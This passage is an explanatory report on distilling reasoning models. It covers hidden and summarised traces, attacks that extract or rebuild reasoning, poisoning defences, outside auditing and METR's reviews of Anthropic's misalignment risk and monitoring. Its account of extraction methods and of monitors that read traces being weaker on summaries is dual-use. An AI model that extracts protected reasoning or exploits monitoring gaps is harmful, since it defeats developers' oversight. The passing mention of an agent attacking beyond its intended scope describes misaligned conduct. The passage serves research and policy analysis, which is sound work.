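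DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), it had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and trained several smaller open models to imitate them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much the traces matter. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions. It scored 28.3% before any training on R1's outputs, 21.6% after training on R1's answers alone and 43.7% after training on R1's full traces.

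OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return a summary of the reasoning trace with the answer, instead of the full trace. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries were typically about 600 tokens long, roughly a quarter as long as the original reasoning. Whether hiding the full trace stops imitation depends on how much a student model can still learn from the summary.

### What the developers measured

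OpenAI tested this in an experiment published in November 2026, and 日本時事新聞 reports the figures. An Astra-class teacher model worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the teacher's full reasoning traces and another on the summaries that users see. It then gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. One of the two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers.

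| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces | Lead of full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

These scores are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. With about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning was the opposite, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) stresses another of OpenAI's conclusions, that traces of purely defensive work can teach a student general skills that are also useful to attackers.

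Anthropic reports a similar gap, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Full traces clearly help, but a model that scores 71.8% is still good at programming.

The full traces have also become much harder to get. OpenAI had six AI models adaptively try to extract hidden reasoning, using only the information an outside user would have. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two tests, so it's unclear from these figures how much each contributed to the drop.

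On 24 and 25 July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests in the operation that OpenAI later attributed in part to people working for Moonshot AI. At a success rate of 54.0%, that many requests would yield about 8,600 traces. At 0.2%, they would yield about 32, far too few to train on in the usual way. A new attack method could succeed more often than those tested.

Anthropic's figure comes from real use and shows a cut of around 90 to 99% in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The company can count only the extraction it detects, so a method it hasn't noticed would not appear in the figure. The range is also wide. A 90% cut leaves ten times as many tokens as a 99% cut, which may still be plenty for a distiller that was extracting a very large number.

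### Traces rebuilt from summaries

None of these defences protects the answers and summaries, which every customer receives. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write a plausible full reasoning trace from a question, its answer and, if available, a summary. It learned what traces look like from an open model, either R1 or a much weaker one with 1.5 billion weights. They then trained student models on the traces it wrote. The table gives the results when the teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, whose real traces nobody outside OpenAI could use for comparison.

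| Training material | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| Weak open model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Traces rebuilt with the weak model's help | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
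| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Traces rebuilt with R1's help | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |

Training directly on the summaries greatly reduced performance, and training on rebuilt traces restored it. Zhang and colleagues highlight Llama's score on MATH-500, which was 16.4% with summaries and 52.4% with rebuilt traces. That comparison exaggerates the method's benefit, because Llama scored 42.1% without this training and 59.6% with R1's openly available traces. An imitator who already had R1 gained little from GPT-5.4 mini, which is unsurprising because the two models are about equally good at mathematics.

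The rows for the weak model are closer to the situation developers fear, in which the teacher is far better than anything the imitator has. In those rows, the rebuilt traces gave better results than the weak model's own on three of the four tests. But they raised Qwen's scores by only 2 or 3 points, and neither student improved on a programming test. The experiment therefore shows that a student can learn something from a closed model's answers and summaries, but not very much from 10,000 of them. More examples would help. With R1's help and 15,000 questions, Qwen reached 80.8% on MATH-500. Cost is no obstacle at this scale, since 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173.

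### Adding reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues did not train the student further after it had imitated the traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a real rival wanting the best model it could get would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, as many developers do when training their own models. The Oxford-led team first checked that combining the two methods was worthwhile. Its students were small models from three families, and the teacher for the students in the table was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math.

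| Student | No training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |

The combination came first every time, though for the Qwen student it beat reinforcement learning alone by only half a point.

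The two kinds of training do different jobs. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. If a student solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning gives it eight attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 0.8%, so training on that problem achieves almost nothing. If distillation raises the success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 34%, and reinforcement learning can then teach the model to solve the problem reliably. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern when they let student models answer each question many times. Distillation did more to increase the share of problems a student could solve at least once, while reinforcement learning did more to improve its accuracy on a single attempt.

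They also give a theoretical reason. Distillation minimises the average of log(p_teacher / p_student) over the teacher's outputs. This average becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes, so the student learns to spread probability over many approaches, including some that fail. Reinforcement learning then shifts probability towards the ones that work.

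Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning may not prevent imitation. If distillation only has to get the student to succeed occasionally, a rough trace may work as well as an exact one. Javaheri and colleagues tested this by having a weak model, not trained for the task, expand summaries and answers into full-length traces. In the first test the teacher was the open Qwen model, so they could compare the expanded traces with the real ones. Right after distillation, the Llama student did worse with the expanded traces. After reinforcement learning, the gap essentially disappeared on the two harder benchmarks, and both versions did better than a student that had skipped distillation.

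They repeated the test with three closed teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the first two, they had also obtained full traces, using a method they disclosed to the companies, and the expanded summaries were again about as useful as the full traces. They made no such comparison for Gemini. The main comparison leaves out GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, on which students trained on expanded summaries sometimes lost more of their earlier ability. Leaving it out is reasonable, since nobody would attack a closed model to learn school arithmetic, but it means that "about as useful" applies only to the harder problems.

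### Short mathematics problems and long cyber tasks

OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, and its student of full traces stayed ahead. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | OpenAI | Javaheri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Astra-class model | Small open model and three mid-range closed ones |
| Material for the summary student | Summaries as users see them | Full-length traces expanded from summaries and answers |
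| Tasks | Programming and cybersecurity | Mathematics |
| Longest reasoning in the tests | About 520,000 tokens (weighted) | 2,048 tokens |
| Full traces after reinforcement learning | 8 to 10 points ahead at the longest setting | Practically level |

The second row probably matters a good deal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen scored 1.6% on JEEBench after training on raw summaries and over 30% after training on traces rebuilt from them. A rival would presumably rebuild traces too, because doing so is cheap, so OpenAI's comparison may understate what a determined imitator could learn. OpenAI also did only a little reinforcement learning, and a rival with plenty of chips could do more.

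The length of the tasks favours OpenAI's conclusion. A summary of a short proof can mention every important step, but a summary of hours of work on software has to leave out most of what the model tried, and a weak model may not be able to fill the gaps. OpenAI's results fit this explanation, since the student it trained on summaries was ahead on ExploitBench when the reasoning budget was small. The two sets of results therefore agree reasonably well where their conditions are most similar, and differ mainly in what they suggest about long tasks with a leading model as the teacher. OpenAI tested such tasks without expanding the summaries, and the Oxford-led team lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on students with more than 3 billion weights.

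Javaheri and colleagues think summaries would reveal enough for imitation in long agentic tasks too, because an agent also shows many intermediate results. They may be right, but they haven't tested this. For now, the evidence suggests that hiding traces does little to protect reasoning short enough to fit on a page, though it makes imitation slower and more expensive and perhaps leaves the copy weaker at long tasks.

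### Poisoned and rewritten traces

Another option is to show customers a trace that people can read but students learn little from. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher chooses its words. Normally a model picks each token according to its probability. Antidistillation sampling adds a second consideration, an estimate of how much a student would suffer from training on that token:

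score = log-probability + λ × estimated harm to a student

If two words are equally likely and the harmful one gets a bonus of 1, the teacher will choose it 73% of the time instead of 50%. This doesn't make the teacher's answer worse if both words are equally good. But the words that help a student learn most are often the ones that lead to the right answer, so a large λ causes the teacher to make mistakes.

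Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths of poisoning on a teacher with 1.5 billion weights, which cut its performance on the training questions by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two milder versions had almost caught up with a student trained on unpoisoned traces. The strongest version did lasting damage to the student, but a teacher whose performance had fallen by 86% would also be useless to customers. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

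An imitator who notices poisoned traces can discard them. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) therefore design antidistillation with detectability in mind. But poison that is hard for an imitator to detect will also be hard for honest customers to detect.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes a gentler method, PART. The teacher reasons as usual, then a small second model rewrites the trace, removing self-talk and reordering the intermediate conclusions. The rewrite is meant to keep all the information a person would want. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a student with 32 billion weights scored 46.88% after training on rewritten traces and 54.17% after training on the originals.

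This would be good for users if it lasted, because they would see far more than a summary gives them. But a 7-point loss may not deter a rival, and reinforcement learning might remove it, as it did with mild poisoning. Zhang and colleagues also found that some students learned more from tidy rebuilt traces than from R1's real ones, which contain dead ends. Removing the self-talk may therefore hinder a student less than changing the order does.

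Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to one answer at a time can work in general. A mathematician who asks for a proof and a rival who wants to teach its model to prove theorems may send the same request, and leaving steps out of the proof would hurt both. They think looking for patterns across many requests is more promising, though distillers spread their requests across many accounts and developers seem to detect most campaigns only afterwards. A developer can also refuse a whole subject. Anthropic stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to copy its cybersecurity skills but also kept legitimate customers from using them.

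### What a summary leaves out

Anthropic's classifier, which blocks attempts to extract reasoning, wrongly stops fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, but a customer who sends a million requests could still lose several hundred. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, including those it blocks by mistake. OpenAI has not published its false-alarm rate. Companies also lose revenue when they turn away distillers, who are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has given up a meaningful amount this way.

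Hiding traces also has some benefits for users. Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries stop models from revealing passwords and other secrets that appear in their reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues argue that obscuring reasoning reduces transparency for users without preventing theft. OpenAI's evidence suggests that their claim about theft is too strong for long tasks. The loss of transparency is hard to dispute, and it is why O'Shei objects to hidden traces.

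The loss is greatest for anyone outside the company who wants to monitor a model, since monitors that read Astra's traces did much better than those that saw only its actions. OpenAI says that keeping traces monitorable is a core goal of its research, but a hospital or bank that runs its own monitor on OpenAI's agents can see only their actions and a summary of their reasoning. The hospital or bank also needs OpenAI's cooperation to check that summary against the full trace, because OpenAI's usage policies have forbidden attempts to extract protected reasoning since 20 November 2026.

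Developers could measure this loss by running the same monitor on full traces and on summaries and publishing both results. The distillation experiments are a poor guide to its size, because a student model needs the steps that lead to the solution, and a good summary keeps those. But a summary can easily leave out a single remark that a monitor may need, such as the Hugging Face agent's note that the attack was outside its intended scope, because the remark contributes nothing to the solution.

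## Can a model be shown to some people and kept from others?

A hospital that can't read an agent's full reasoning traces could rely on an auditor who can. The developer would then need to know that the auditor won't leak anything, and the hospital would need a reason to trust the auditor's conclusions. Other industries have long experience of preventing leaks. Giving outsiders a reason for trust is harder, because they can't check the auditor's conclusions against evidence they can't see.

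### Inspecting weights without taking them away

Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors inside access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. One is an interface through which the auditor sends an instruction, such as "record the activations for these prompts and train a classifier on them", and the developer's computers run it and return the result. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already worked a little like this, since customers could train the model further without holding its weights. In another version, auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and submit them to run on the real ones.

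Withholding a model's weights doesn't guarantee that they stay secret. If an interface to the loan model reports that debt contributed −2.0 to the score of someone who owes 20, the auditor can work out that the weight is −0.10. Casper and colleagues give a similar warning about neural networks, and suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have someone rule on the objections. That person would need to be independent, or the developer could use the procedure to block awkward tests. Casper and colleagues consider it an open problem to design an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

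Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, on its machines, with unrestricted access. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Legal duties can support either arrangement. Financial auditors, for example, sign confidentiality clauses, and US law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think such rules could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that employees already pose. Employees may pose the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

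However, an auditor that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key it used to access public AI models in March 2026. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

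Some audits need much less access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always get at least black-box access, which exposes no proprietary code and works for any kind of model. To decide what else an auditor needs, they suggest treating the audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a lender approves men and women at the same rate, and works out what evidence would overturn it. To detect a gap between approval rates of 60% and 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the gap, the auditor needs about 390 applicants of each sex. This method works well for a precise legal question but is much less help in deciding whether a language model is deceptive, because nobody knows which test would settle that.

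### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography can establish some facts about a model without anyone seeing inside it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A lender could use one like this:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short code computed from its weights and a long random number. It can't later find other weights that fit the code. Without the random number, a rival could try every plausible set of four weights until one matched.
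2. For each applicant, the lender computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to that person's data, give the decision in the letter.
3. The applicant or an auditor checks the proof, which takes far less computing than producing it.

Such proofs can show that a lender uses the same model for everyone, that the model an auditor approved in March is still in use in June, or that a hidden model reached a certain score on a test. Researchers have also designed proofs that a model meets a chosen measure of fairness. But no proof can establish that the measure was good or that the applicant's data were correct. The proofs also don't hide what the outputs reveal, so if the lender returns exact probabilities, a rival can still copy the loan model with four queries.

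The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues proved that a language model with 13 billion weights had processed a text correctly. Each proof took up to 15 minutes, while the processing itself takes about a second or less on a similar chip. Later systems are faster, but proving every step of an agent's work would still take far more computation than the work itself.

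Auditors can avoid most of that work by sampling. Suppose the lender commits to all its decisions, and an auditor then picks 100 at random and demands proofs for those. If the lender secretly used a different model in 5% of cases, the auditor has a 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, chance of catching at least one.

### A refused phone contract

EU law gives a refused applicant an explanation and leaves any dispute about secrecy to a public authority or a court. The applicant needs neither the model's weights nor a proof about them. The leading case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and the parties disagreed about what that meant.

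The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because the person must be able to understand the decision to contest it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which the sentence "With debt of 14 thousand, you would have been approved" partly does.

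The word "actually" in the court's standard seems to rule out an explanation that matches the decision but misdescribes the model, like the postcode rule for the lender's refusals. The ruling does not stop a lender from supplying its formula together with an explanation. For a model with four weights, that would tell a determined applicant more than an explanation alone.

A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that a national law can't decide every case in advance. This procedure is a good template for selective disclosure, because the authority or court that sees the secret is independent of the company and can order its release.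 But it is slow, and the Court's ruling came almost three years after a Vienna court asked for it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring. Lenders will have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final choice. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone the act's main rules for these systems, including the rule that defines them, to 2 December 2027, so applicants may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then.

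In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But the official commentary on the rules says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. For scoring systems, it lets lenders compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed average an income of 42, a debt of 16 and 2.5 years in work.

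| Factor | Refused applicant against all applicants | Against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Years employed | −0.4 | −0.1 |

All three factors look about equally important under the first method, but debt is clearly the main reason under the second. Both methods are lawful, so the lender can choose the comparison that suits it.

### What METR read and the public did not

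A developer usually decides who sees the evidence for its claims that its most advanced models are safe, and no court routinely examines those claims. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and lets METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, review fuller versions.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from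 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have been too optimistic, with no way of knowing it. The review corrected that impression without publishing the examples, which is an achievement for selective disclosure. But readers still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was, or whether METR judged the examples fairly. METR had also seen only what Anthropic chose to write down.

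An earlier review shows that an evaluator with access to a private report may still not accept it. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

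### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' access. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive it. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff got nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

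In its first large assessment under closer access, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. METR still couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

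METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders could check much less of the work. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say whether they depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

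METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, so a reader can reasonably be more confident in those conclusions than in the estimate of Anthropic's speed.

METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was, though it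 wasn't false. It is hard to see how a rival could have used that information.

The line mattered because Anthropic used this kind of threshold as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

A company that invites evaluators in can normally ask them to leave. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies by law. The newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 that the draft had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until such a law passes, evaluators' access in the US depends largely on the companies' consent.

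### Choosing the auditor and publishing the findings

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom an organisation hires to examine it, from third-party auditors, who examine it without being hired. METR is somewhere in between. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it access and free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator would find it hard to do its job without this access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies even if they pay it nothing.

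Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

In its published reviews, METR has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it goes easy on the company. The reviews can't show whether an evaluator less close to Anthropic would have been harsher. Even if METR is impartial, companies can still choose their evaluators, so another company could pick a friendlier one or turn away one it didn't want. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic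 declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

Rules on auditors in other fields reduce this problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and bars an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A regulator could go further and choose the auditor instead of the company, but it would need enough expertise to choose well.

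Control over publication matters just as much. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it, although METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the review's conclusions didn't change. By November the terms were better for METR's conclusions, but readers got much less of the evidence.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why that loss is serious. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report, accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that readers shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can see which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to hire lenient ones without being noticed.

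Cotra also wants rival companies to learn enough about each other's safety practices to copy them. This only partly conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redaction. Details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors build stronger models. But the company could publish much more about how its monitoring failed and still keep its commercial lead, because that information would mostly help competitors monitor their own models.

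### What the public can check

People outside these arrangements depend on what companies publish. A Stanford-led team runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use their models.

| Edition | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
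| December 2025 | 40 | 95 | 14 |

IBM scored the 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall in the average since 2024 exaggerates the trend somewhat, because the team changed some of the questions and added companies. But Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31. The index measures what companies disclose, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone has checked the disclosures or that the models are safe. IBM's score suggests that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, though IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model.

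In November 2026, the House of Commons committee for business and science asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on research speed. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December because the information could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

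The committee's chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that this didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. This distinction seems right, since Anthropic says it fears competitors and the committee isn't one. A confidential copy might still leak, and the members would probably need a specialist to help them judge it. But Anthropic didn't choose the members, and they could tell the public whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence.
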